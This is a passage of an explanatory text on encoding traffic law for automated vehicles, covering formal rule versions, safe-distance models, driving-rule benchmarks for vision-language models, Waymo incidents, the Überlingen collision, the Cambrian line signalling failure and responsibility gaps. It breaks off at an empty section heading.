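"Generally" was one of the terms that remained open to interpretation. It allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off in a queue, and nobody can list them all. The researchers therefore wrote two versions of the rule. The strict version requires every car outside a convoy to keep the full gap, so a car that meets it certainly complies with the law. The lenient version requires this only of those travelling faster than 10 metres per second, so a car that fails it certainly breaks the law. A car that follows too closely at 8 metres per second fails the strict version but not the lenient one, and only a court could say whether it has broken the law.

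### A duty that outlasts the signal

Some rules also state how long a duty lasts. Engineers can express this in temporal logic, which adds symbols for "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Suppose a police officer directing traffic signals a driver to stop, and the driver must wait until an officer waves them on. With G for "at every moment", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

G( stop → (¬enter W release) )

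The expression "a W b" means that a stays true until b happens, or for good if b never happens. In words, whenever an officer signals the car to stop, the car stays out of the junction from then on until an officer releases it. A programmer might instead write

G( see_stop → ¬enter )

This version keeps the car out of the junction whenever it can detect the stop signal. The two formulas produce the same behaviour while the officer is in view, but different behaviour when a lorry drives between the officer and the car.

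A Waymo car behaved as the second formula would predict on 8 May 2026, the date TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* cites from the company's recall filing. The car recognised an officer's stop signal and halted at the line, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying an officer's command while something blocked the view, and it knew of no other collision with this cause. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, The Straits Times reports.

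This encounter would have counted as a success in an error rate for hand signals, because the car read the signal correctly. It is unclear from the accounts of the filing why the car stopped obeying the command. Engineers may have written the rule to apply only while the officer was visible, in which case the car followed a different rule from the one the officer meant. Or they may have written the right rule, and the software may have lost its record of the signal.

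Even the better formula leaves its main terms undefined. "Stop" does not specify whether the order must come from an officer or could come from a road worker or a bystander at a crash. "Release" might include a wave meant for the car behind. If the officer goes home without waving anyone on, the formula keeps the car waiting for ever, while a human driver would soon work out that the officer had left. The law doesn't set a time limit, so programmers have to choose one. They could let the duty expire after two minutes without sight of the officer, but a long queue of lorries might hide the officer for longer than that.

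### Two safe distances from one formula

The safe-distance formula in Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model assumes the worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up during its response time and only then brakes, with at least a certain force. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

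Suppose one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the front car may brake at 8 metres per second squared. During a response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before it brakes. One company assumes that its cars will then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and another assumes at least 6.

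| | Company A: at least 4 m/s² | Company B: at least 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

A gap of 30 metres is 8 metres more than company B's software requires and more than 10 metres less than company A's requires. Both companies can truthfully claim that their cars keep a safe distance, but the difference matters when their cars meet. If one of B's cars changes lanes and ends up 25 metres ahead of one of A's, it has left enough room under B's rule but has cut in dangerously under A's. A's car then brakes to restore the gap, and the traffic behind may have to brake too.

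Both figures are valid readings of the German rule, but each has a drawback. A's larger gap takes up road space and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. B's gap depends on good brakes and tyres. If a heavy load limits B's car to braking at 4 metres per second squared and the car in front brakes at 8, B's car hits it at about 44 km/h.

Some legal systems narrow the choice. French law requires a gap of at least two seconds, which is 40 metres at this speed. A's cars would barely comply, while B's would break the law whenever they followed at 22 metres. Many German drivers keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which here gives 36 metres. The industry standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions a carmaker should consider in such a model but doesn't set their values.

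### The same scene in another country

A car can also apply one country's rule where another's is in force. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which some developers are building into driving systems. It used 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real street scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The models had to work out the country from clues such as number plates and signs, and then apply that country's rules.

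One example is turning right at a red light, which is often legal in China and the US and generally illegal in Japan, Singapore and the UK. People in the last three countries drive on the left, so a right turn takes them across oncoming traffic. The closer equivalent there is a left turn on red, which Singapore permits at junctions with a special sign. The rule also varies within countries. New York City bans right turns on red unless a sign allows them, while most of the US allows them unless a sign bans them.

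A model called Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0 percent of the American perception questions correctly and 16.4 percent of the Japanese ones. Guessing would probably have done better, which suggests that the model was consistently choosing another country's answer. Japan's stop sign, for example, is a red triangle pointing down, the shape many countries use for "give way". With the relevant rule added to the question, the Japanese score rose to 82.4 percent. The images were the same, so most of the original errors came from missing knowledge of the rule.

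Ma, Xiao and Jiang also sorted by hand about 500 errors made by a second model, InternVL3-8B, and a retrained version of it. In Japan, 84 percent of the original model's sampled errors came from failing to apply the local rule. Supplying rules is also risky, because the models did noticeably worse when given one that didn't match the scene, and they tended to follow it anyway. A car near a border might likewise follow the wrong rules if it loaded the wrong country's handbook.

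These scores are weak evidence about cars on the road. The researchers tested only fairly small, openly available models, and the test didn't involve driving. InternVL3-8B got 61.0 percent of the answers right with the images and still got 48.5 percent right without them, partly because a cautious option such as slowing down is often correct. Retraining on local rules raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 57.9 to 75.7 percent, but the training covered the same six countries as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform in other countries.

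Larger models also have trouble when several rules apply at once. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on the rules of five countries, one country at a time. Each question involved either one rule or a combination of two. Accuracy fell as the combinations became more complex, and fell most when one rule required an action that another prohibited. Thirty human drivers scored above 98 percent on a sample of the questions. The right answer to each conflict was based on a fixed order of priority, so a model that preferred another defensible order would have lost marks. Newer models may do better.

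Models that work only with legal text show similar limits. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes models trained on German traffic law whose performance varied on questions about Austrian and Irish rules. No legal expert had checked the questions. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that language models asked to derive driving requirements from the law often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss ones that apply. Its own method, which links the law to a structured description of the traffic scene, improved the matching of Chinese laws to situations by 29.1 percent.

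A robotaxi company that launches in one mapped city at a time can load the local rules in advance and test them there. Differences in local rules are a more serious problem for privately owned cars that cross borders.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

Some rules have no sign or marking for a camera to read. California Highway Patrol officers sometimes hold back freeway traffic by driving slowly in front of it, often weaving across the lanes, so that someone can remove a hazard ahead. They call this a traffic break. California's driver handbook tells drivers not to pass the patrol car until the officers switch off its emergency lights.

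On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where officers were slowing traffic to clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, citing what police told NBC Bay Area, reports that several officers blocked the Waymo with their cars and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening and hesitates before a patrol car swerves into the gap. TecnoAndroid adds that the Waymo was briefly on the hard shoulder. The police said they had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident.

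Other details are less certain. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says that the officers were protecting workers and a construction vehicle, and that the Waymo tried to speed past. Richman's *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* points out that one copy of the video on Reddit is labeled as sped up, so the car's speed is hard to judge from the footage online.

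The cause is not publicly known. The software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police vehicles. It may have recognised them but applied the ordinary rule for slow vehicles, which lets a driver pass when there is room. Or it may have detected a closure and given it too little weight. The hesitation in the video is compatible with all three explanations. Focus's Ukrainian report, *Автопілот не захотів стояти в заторі*, states as fact that the software mistook the patrol cars for ordinary obstacles. It offers no evidence, and the Motor1 article by Potter that it cites makes no such claim.

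Waymo's recall filing of 19 November gives the best clue. According to Tiền Phong, it lists eight cars that, between 1 October and 6 November, failed to correctly recognise freeway lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The date and the patrol vehicles suggest that the Interstate 280 car was one of the eight. If so, Waymo attributes the incident to a recognition failure. That could mean that the software did not identify the police cars, or that it identified them but did not treat their slow driving as an order to stay behind. Only in the second case did the car and the officers apply different rules. The car's logs could show which happened, but Waymo has not published them.

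California's DMV cited this incident, along with the one near Burlingame, when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### Whether a car should ever break a rule

On Interstate 280 the safe action was also the lawful one, but the two sometimes differ. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) argues that an automated vehicle should be able to break a traffic rule when doing so carries less risk of harm than obeying it. The paper develops a recommendation from a 2020 report for the European Commission. Its two main cases are exceeding the speed limit and mounting the kerb. A car might, for example, roll onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance through.

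They argue that traffic law already depends on discretion. British law uses terms such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration", and the police often respond to a small breach with a warning or never see it. An automated vehicle records its own speed, so every speeding breach leaves evidence. Prosecuting every one would hold the car to a stricter standard than any human driver faces.

Reed and colleagues attach conditions to this freedom. The vehicle must compare the risks of obeying and of breaking the rule, and its maker must be able to explain the decision afterwards. They also want governments, with advice from citizens, to define the "ethical goal function" that scores possible outcomes. The function could differ between regions and change over time. Companies could vary their cars' driving style only within the limits it sets.

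One objection is that other people need to predict what a car will do. A pedestrian who steps out on a green signal relies on cars stopping at their red one. Reed and colleagues agree that this matters and cite a 2021 study by Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that the way they stopped at junctions probably contributed. This evidence could support either side, since a car that follows a rule more literally than people do may also surprise the driver behind.

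A second objection is that the car estimates the risk with the same software that may have misread the scene. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was also moving to reduce danger. A goal function also brings back the problem of choosing weights, and a mistake by the government would affect every company's cars.

A car that plans ahead can also avoid some situations in which breaking a rule seems justified. Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry that travels at 72 km/h on a two-lane road with a limit of 80 km/h, and has to gain 60 metres on it. This takes 27 seconds on the wrong side of the road at the limit, but only 12 seconds at 90 km/h. Speeding is safer once the car has pulled out, but the car would have needed no exception if it had stayed behind the lorry. The argument for an exception is stronger when someone else creates the danger, as when a lorry starts to reverse towards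 a car waiting at a red light.

Whether an action breaks a rule can also depend on the country. Reed and colleagues give the example of a human driver who passes a red light to make way for an ambulance. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs. German law requires drivers to clear the way at once, and many drivers there take this to include edging past a red light.

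Written exceptions avoid much of this difficulty. British drivers may already cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a car that does so is lawful and predictable, and engineers can test this behaviour. Nobody can write an exception for every situation, as Reed and colleagues would point out. But software that is generally free to weigh risks needs reliable estimates of rare dangers, and there is little public evidence that it can make them. Until there is, it is better for the car to ask remote staff for help in an unforeseen case, provided that enough of them are available.

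### A highway code for machines

Governments could also publish traffic rules in a form that software can read directly. A digital highway code could set the braking assumption in the distance formula, so that companies A and B keep the same gap. It could also state whether "vehicle" includes trams. Every carmaker would receive changes to the law on the same day and in the same words.

Officials in California can now declare an emergency area that automated vehicles may not enter and that any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A boundary on a map leaves little to interpret, but a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave, so the regulations make the penalty depend on the circumstances.

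Most traffic rules are harder to convert. In the same workshop volume as Westhofen's paper, Hanif Bhuiyan and colleagues formalised the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which contain phrases such as "clear view". Their logic lets a specific rule override a general one, so it can handle exceptions that the law already lists. Someone still has to decide how many metres make a view clear. If the code sets the minimum at 200, it will class a driver with 190 metres of empty, straight road as breaking the law, but not one with 210 metres on a wet and busy road. Under the original wording, a court can treat the second driver as the more dangerous one.

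Westhofen and colleagues observe that lawmakers often leave terms in traffic rules vague on purpose, because this keeps the rules short and lets them cover cases that nobody foresaw. A digital traffic code for automated cars could also leave two versions of one rule in force. If human drivers had to keep a "safe" distance and automated cars had to keep 40 metres, a court dealing with a crash between them would have to decide whether 35 metres was safe.

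About 69 of the German project's 111 rules had no undefined terms, so an official digital code could probably settle most motorway rules. For the others, a government could follow the project's approach and publish two versions of each rule, one describing what certainly complies and the other what certainly does not. Courts would decide the cases in between. Companies would have good reason to keep to what certainly complies. Their cars would then leave larger gaps than the law requires, and human drivers would often pull into them.

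Britain has so far chosen to accept some risk that self-driving vehicles will break traffic rules. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a self-driving vehicle as travelling legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is "acceptably low", and regulators have to decide how low that is.

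## When two systems give conflicting instructions

Even if every carmaker and court read a traffic rule the same way, a vehicle could still receive two valid but contradictory instructions. This tends to happen at the boundary between systems designed by different organisations, even though each system may meet its own specification. Sometimes both instructions are clear, but there is no agreed rule for which one takes precedence. In other cases, two systems hold the same data but interpret it differently. Control can also pass from one system to another at a point where neither protects the vehicle.

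The aviation and rail cases below involve only conventional automation, not machine learning. They still matter for learned systems, because replacing either system with a more accurate model would not remove the conflict. A learned controller that received "climb" and "descend" at once would need a precedence rule as much as a human crew does. Without one, which instruction it followed would depend on its training, and nobody would have chosen that outcome.

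### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and data stored by TCAS, the collision avoidance system.

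Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was handling them alone while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second desk and trying to phone its destination airport on a line that had failed. Work on the radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He had to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 (UTC) to keep the aircraft properly apart, but he gave the order a minute after that.

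| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as they begin to descend | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and the captain does so |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
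| 21:35:10 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no assigned duties on this flight pointed out that TCAS had instructed them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right. It was to their left, so the captain probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

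Either system could have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on it. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, the two aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. TCAS is designed for pilots who respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews had followed it that way, the gap would have been more than 1,400 feet.

TCAS could also reverse its instructions during an encounter, but the version on board did so only if the higher aircraft had become the lower one and the two were more than 100 feet apart vertically. These two descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart. A later version, which European rules have required on airliners since December 2015, can reverse its instructions in such a case.

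### What the manuals told the crews

The crews had learned to use TCAS from documents that contradicted each other about its authority. Some of these documents came from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards.

| Document | Guidance in 2002 |
|---|---|
| ICAO procedures for pilots | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority to decide how to resolve a conflict |
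| ICAO technical annex | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but pilots must follow it even against a controller's clearance |
| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and obeying controllers are the most important ways to avoid a collision; another chapter prohibits manoeuvres opposite to TCAS |
| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction |
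| Leaflet from European regulators | If TCAS and a controller conflict, pilots should follow TCAS |

Only the leaflet and the manufacturer's guide dealt directly with conflicting instructions from the two systems. The leaflet did not legally bind either airline, because their home countries did not belong to the group of regulators that issued it.

The BFU named the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as an immediate cause of the accident and the incomplete, partly contradictory rules as a systemic one. The captain's own manual prohibited the descent, although he was obeying a controller whose orders normally bind a crew. Training had not prepared him well for the choice, because the Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises left out conflicts with a controller.

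The investigators argued that TCAS can work only if crews always follow it. It coordinates the two aircraft so that one climbs and the other descends, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time. It also recalculates every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that answers its radio signals. Still, pilots who receive a TCAS instruction to climb seldom have better information, especially at night.

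### The near miss over Japan and the new rule

A similar conflict had put far more people at risk 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board approached each other near the city of Yaizu. A trainee controller mixed up their flight numbers and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its TCAS then instructed the crew to climb, but the captain kept descending. The other aircraft, a DC-10, also descended, following its own TCAS. The 747's captain saw it and dived beneath it at the last moment, injuring about 100 people.

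ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or of the ground ahead still take precedence over TCAS.

Pilots have not always followed TCAS instructions. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported how pilots near Boston had responded to instructions to climb. Only 13 percent responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent moved the wrong way. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the climb unnecessary, so the 24 percent figure does not show how many obeyed a controller instead. The data also cover only one area and are now old.

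The original conflict recurred near Bern in June 2011, when one crew followed TCAS at first and then returned to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres) horizontally, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum. Some Airbus aircraft now let the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre, so the crew no longer has to choose under pressure. On other aircraft, better advice from a successor such as ACAS X will still help only if pilots follow it.

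### The speed restrictions that stayed on the screen

Unlike the Tupolev's crew, who knew that their instructions conflicted, the signallers in the Cambrian line incident of October 2017 saw no conflict, because their screen still showed speed restrictions that the trains no longer had. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how this happened.

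The line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to give people at level crossings more time to see a train coming. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds before a train travelling at 30 km/h arrives, but only 9 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

Signallers entered these restrictions into a server, which passed them to the radio block centre, the computer that sends each train its speed limits and permission to proceed. A restart erased the temporary restrictions from the centre's memory, so the server had to send them again. The signallers then compared the flags on their screen with a printed list before letting trains move. The table shows what each part held.

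| | Server | Radio block centre | Signallers' screen | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restart, 19 October | Seven restrictions | Seven restrictions | Seven green flags | All restrictions that applied to them |
| After the restart, about 23:10 | A stored copy, probably corrupted, that it failed to send | No restrictions | Seven green flags, left over from before | No permission to move |
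| After signallers resumed service, 23:19 | The same | No restrictions | Seven green flags | Permission to move, without restrictions |
| 10:02 the next day | The same | No restrictions | Seven green flags | One passes a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h |

One part of the server's program sent restrictions to the radio block centre and processed the centre's reports for the screen. When this part failed, both jobs stopped. The server also wrongly activated the button that signallers click to resume service. Signallers took a green flag to mean that the radio block centre now held the restriction, but after the failure it showed only that the centre had held the restriction before the restart.

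This was only partly a system failure, because one component, the server, had a fault. A corrupted database was the likely cause, but staff overwrote the logs while restoring service, so RAIB could not confirm it. The other parts worked as specified. The radio block centre transmitted the data it held, the trains enforced that data, and the signallers carried out their check.

The radio block centre had to meet the highest of four safety levels, at which a dangerous failure should occur less than about once in a billion hours, but the server met only the second-lowest. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up for this weakness, which it could do only if their screen received its data by a separate path. Nobody wrote this requirement down. Engineers in France prepared the specification for colleagues in Spain, who probably didn't know that the paths had to be separate.

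A French high-speed line with a similar design avoided the problem almost by accident. Its signallers had no screen for temporary restrictions, so they would have had to ask track maintenance staff to check them after every restart. To avoid this, engineers moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The British safety case relied partly on documents from the French project, but its reviewers did not learn of the change.

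RAIB recommended a technical solution so that signallers would no longer need to verify the restrictions, along with better safety checks and record-keeping. Britain's rail regulator closed the last two of the five recommendations in March 2024, according to a letter by Stewart (2024).

### Where ETCS changes or ends

The Cambrian trains used ETCS, a common standard that lets each country set some values, such as the speed limit for driving by sight, the distance a train may roll before it brakes, and how it responds to losing radio contact. Trains receive these values from equipment on the track or by radio.

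For example, one country might make trains brake after 20 seconds without contact, while its neighbour allows 60. At 160 km/h, a train would travel about 890 metres before braking in the first country and 2.7 kilometres in the second. The same equipment would be working correctly in both, but a driver used to one network could expect the wrong response on the other.

A train without valid national values uses the standard's defaults. These set a cautious limit of 30 km/h for driving by sight but no time limit for lost radio contact. The train must still stop at the end of its permitted track, but this is less strict than a national rule that makes trains brake after 20 seconds without contact.

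A train can also lose protection where ETCS hands over to an older national system. In a hypothetical example, a curve with a 60 km/h limit lies 2 kilometres past the boundary. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs 1.2 kilometres to slow to that limit, so it must start braking no later than 800 metres past the boundary. ETCS does not slow the train because it does not need to brake before the handover. The older system warns drivers only at signals, and there are none between the boundary and the curve. Both systems meet their specifications, but only the driver can prevent the train from taking the curve too fast.

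In 2013, a train derailed near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, on a curve beyond the end of ETCS coverage, where the older system did not enforce the speed limit. The designers of each system could reasonably have assumed that someone else was responsible for the curve.

### One message at a road junction

Roads have many such boundaries because, as the IET points out, different organisations govern vehicles, road infrastructure and road users. Connected vehicles add more. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) describes systems in which a carmaker, a roadside equipment company and a cloud operator each hold part of the record. A cloud software update could change how roadside equipment behaves and create a danger in the car, and none of the three would have the full record.

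In a hypothetical example, a crew is repairing the kerb lane of a two-lane approach to a junction, in a country that drives on the right. The city runs a roadside unit that broadcasts to nearby cars, a mapping company runs a cloud service, and a carmaker wrote the car's software. At 9:00 the crew sends the message "lane 1 closed, 60 minutes" to the roadside unit and the cloud service, which both pass it on to cars.

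| | Which lane is closed | How much of it | When the closure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside unit | The kerb lane | The last 100 metres before the junction | At 10:00 |
| Cloud service | The lane nearest the centre | The whole road back to the previous junction | When the crew reports that it has finished |
| Car | The lane that the sender identifies | The stretch that the sender identifies | 60 minutes after the car receives the message |

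The work overruns until 10:20. A car that arrives at 10:05 receives no message from the roadside unit, which has stopped broadcasting. The cloud service still reports the centre lane as closed, so the car moves into the kerb lane, where the crew is working. A second car, which received the roadside message at 9:55, still avoids the kerb lane at 10:50, half an hour after the crew has left.

Each system has followed its own specification. The first car's cameras may still detect the cones, but its planner has to weigh them against a digital message that implies the lane is open. If the planner gives the message too much weight, a more accurate camera model won't keep the car out of the lane.

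Confusion over lane numbers is realistic because data formats can count lanes differently. In the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US format for roadworks data, lane 1 is the leftmost lane. In the European format for hazard warnings between vehicles and roadside units, it is the outermost lane, which is on the right in most of Europe. Software that copied the lane number unchanged when converting between the formats would mark the wrong lane as closed.

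Butt and colleagues combine 154 requirements from the EU's AI Act, an international standard and a US framework into 12 controls, and assign each control to the vehicle, the roadside or the cloud. After a crash at this junction, their scheme could help investigators find out who held which record, but it would not settle what "lane 1" means. They have tested it only with their own software on four model deployments, and they acknowledge that this does not show it would work in practice.

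### Four remedies

Engineers could give one source precedence, agree on shared definitions, or confirm that an instruction has reached the vehicle as intended. They could also make the vehicle follow the stricter interpretation when two differ, though none of these remedies works in every case.

| Remedy | Überlingen | Cambrian line | Curve beyond ETCS | Lane message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One precedence rule | Prevents the collision if both crews follow it | No help, because nobody sees a conflict | No help, because neither system gives an instruction | Little help at 10:05, when only the wrong message remains |
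| Shared definitions | Little help, because "climb" and "descend" were clear | Helps if a green flag must show current data | Helps only if they state who protects the curve | Corrects the lane and the end time |
| End-to-end confirmation | Probably too slow | Reveals the missing restrictions | Works if the older system can reply | Works for cars that can reply |
| Stricter reading | Impossible, because neither instruction is stricter | Slows trains until staff confirm the restrictions | Slows trains before the boundary | Closes both lanes |

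At Überlingen, having one rule mattered more than which system it put first. A rule that always put the controller first would also have prevented the collision, although it would have been a worse rule in general. A precedence rule works only if everyone involved knows it and someone can see both instructions.

TCAS could transmit its instructions to air traffic control, but the authorities had not yet activated that link. If the link had been active, the controller might have seen the instruction to climb three seconds before he repeated his order to descend, because the radar picture probably refreshed at 21:35:00. He would have had only those three seconds to notice the instruction, understand it and change his mind, with another aircraft waiting for him.

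Staff on the Cambrian line had plenty of time to check the restored speed restrictions. They eventually confirmed them by running a test train slowly along the line while its driver made sure they appeared on the cab display. This tested the whole path from the server to the train, whereas the signallers' routine check had covered only their own screen. A radio block centre could do the same automatically if it sent its list of restrictions back through separate software.

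Following the stricter reading suits railways because slower trains are usually safer. The Cambrian system restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, so a temporary 30 km/h limit after each restart would have caused only occasional delays. At the invented curve, slowing every train to 60 km/h at the boundary would add about 75 seconds to each trip. On the road, a car that could not determine which lane was closed would treat both as closed and stop. This would protect the crew, but if every connected car did it, they would block the junction.

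The first remedy for the lane message should be shared definitions, because the other remedies depend on them. A car can't reliably confirm a message about "lane 1" unless the crew and the carmaker use the term for the same lane. The definitions should also specify that a closure lasts until the crew ends it, with regular broadcasts to show that it is still in force. If the broadcasts stop without an all-clear, cars should slow down and check for workers.

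### When one instruction is a gesture

Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have adopted, directions from an authorised official override signs, traffic lights and road markings. A car should therefore go if it detects a police officer waving it through a red light.

The rule that officers outrank traffic lights is much harder to apply than the rule for TCAS. A TCAS instruction comes from a short, fixed list, applies to one aircraft, and ends when the system announces "clear of conflict". It can be unclear whom a gesture is for and when it lapses, as with the officer's stop signal described earlier. A wave may also come from a pedestrian greeting a friend. The Waymo car that set off after traffic hid an officer had followed the original gesture, so this rule would not have helped.

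A more practical rule would have the car stop for anyone who appeared to be directing traffic, but pass a red light only for someone it could identify as an officer. A needless stop usually just delays the car, but passing a red light by mistake can cause a collision. Under this rule, the car would also wait if an officer waved it on while a road worker held up a stop sign.

This has drawbacks too. A prankster could halt a car by raising a hand, and a car that failed to recognise a plain-clothes officer might block a fire engine. Remote assistance staff could help, but they see the same ambiguous wave through the car's cameras and would need a way to speak to the officer. Police could instead carry a device that sends nearby cars an authenticated order specifying the lane, direction and end time. Police and carmakers would then have to agree on how to number the lanes.

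## Who is responsible when control is shared

In 2007, five years after the mid-air collision over Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic controller's employer of negligent homicide. The accident involved only conventional automation, and people had made the decisions behind it, though identifying them took years. A car that has learned to drive can do things that no person decided on, so there may be nobody responsible for the result.

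### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about responsibility after an accident often mean different things by the word. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) separates four senses, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone or something is causally responsible for a harm if it helped bring it about. Role responsibility is a task or duty that comes with a job. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Legal liability covers punishment and compensation, and for an injured person it mainly means who owes them money.

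In a hypothetical case, a driverless shuttle brakes hard because a six-year-old has chased a ball into the road. A standing passenger falls and breaks her wrist. The shuttle company employs an attendant to make sure everyone sits down, but that morning his manager ordered him to skip the check to save time and threatened to fire him if he refused.

| Sense | Party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The child | Running into the road made the shuttle brake |
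| Having the task | The attendant | His job was to get passengers seated |
| Deserving blame | The manager | She knew the purpose of the check and forced him to skip it |
| Owing compensation | The company | Its contract promises to pay injured passengers, whoever was at fault |

The child is only one of several causes, along with the attendant, the manager and the shuttle. Ryan and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause, but they don't regard it as a moral agent or a legal person, so it can't deserve blame or owe money.

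They also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. A harm is attributable to people who contributed to it voluntarily, while people are accountable if others call on them to answer for it. The passenger may well be angry with the attendant and hold him to account, even though the threat of dismissal made his omission much less voluntary.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

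The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), and thought it made them unethical to use. Applied to vehicles, the argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
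2. The makers of a learning system lack this control and foresight, because its behaviour comes from training and not from rules they wrote.
3. Its users lack them too, because they cannot predict or direct its individual choices.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm it causes.

Matthias contrasted learning machines with conventional programs, whose makers can in principle trace an action back to a rule and correct it. Sparrow compared the programmers of an autonomous system to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do as adults. He also thought it unfair to blame an officer for targets a weapon picked itself, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer.

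The conclusion amounts to a responsibility gap only if someone ought to answer for the harm. A death by lightning leaves no gap, because nobody ought to answer for it. A gap also differs from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't tell who is responsible for it. Ryan and colleagues apply his idea to machine learning, where one system may depend on data, tools and software libraries from dozens of organisations. Better records can help with the problem of many hands, but they can't close a responsibility gap, because even a complete record would show nobody who met the conditions for blame.

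### Objections and replies

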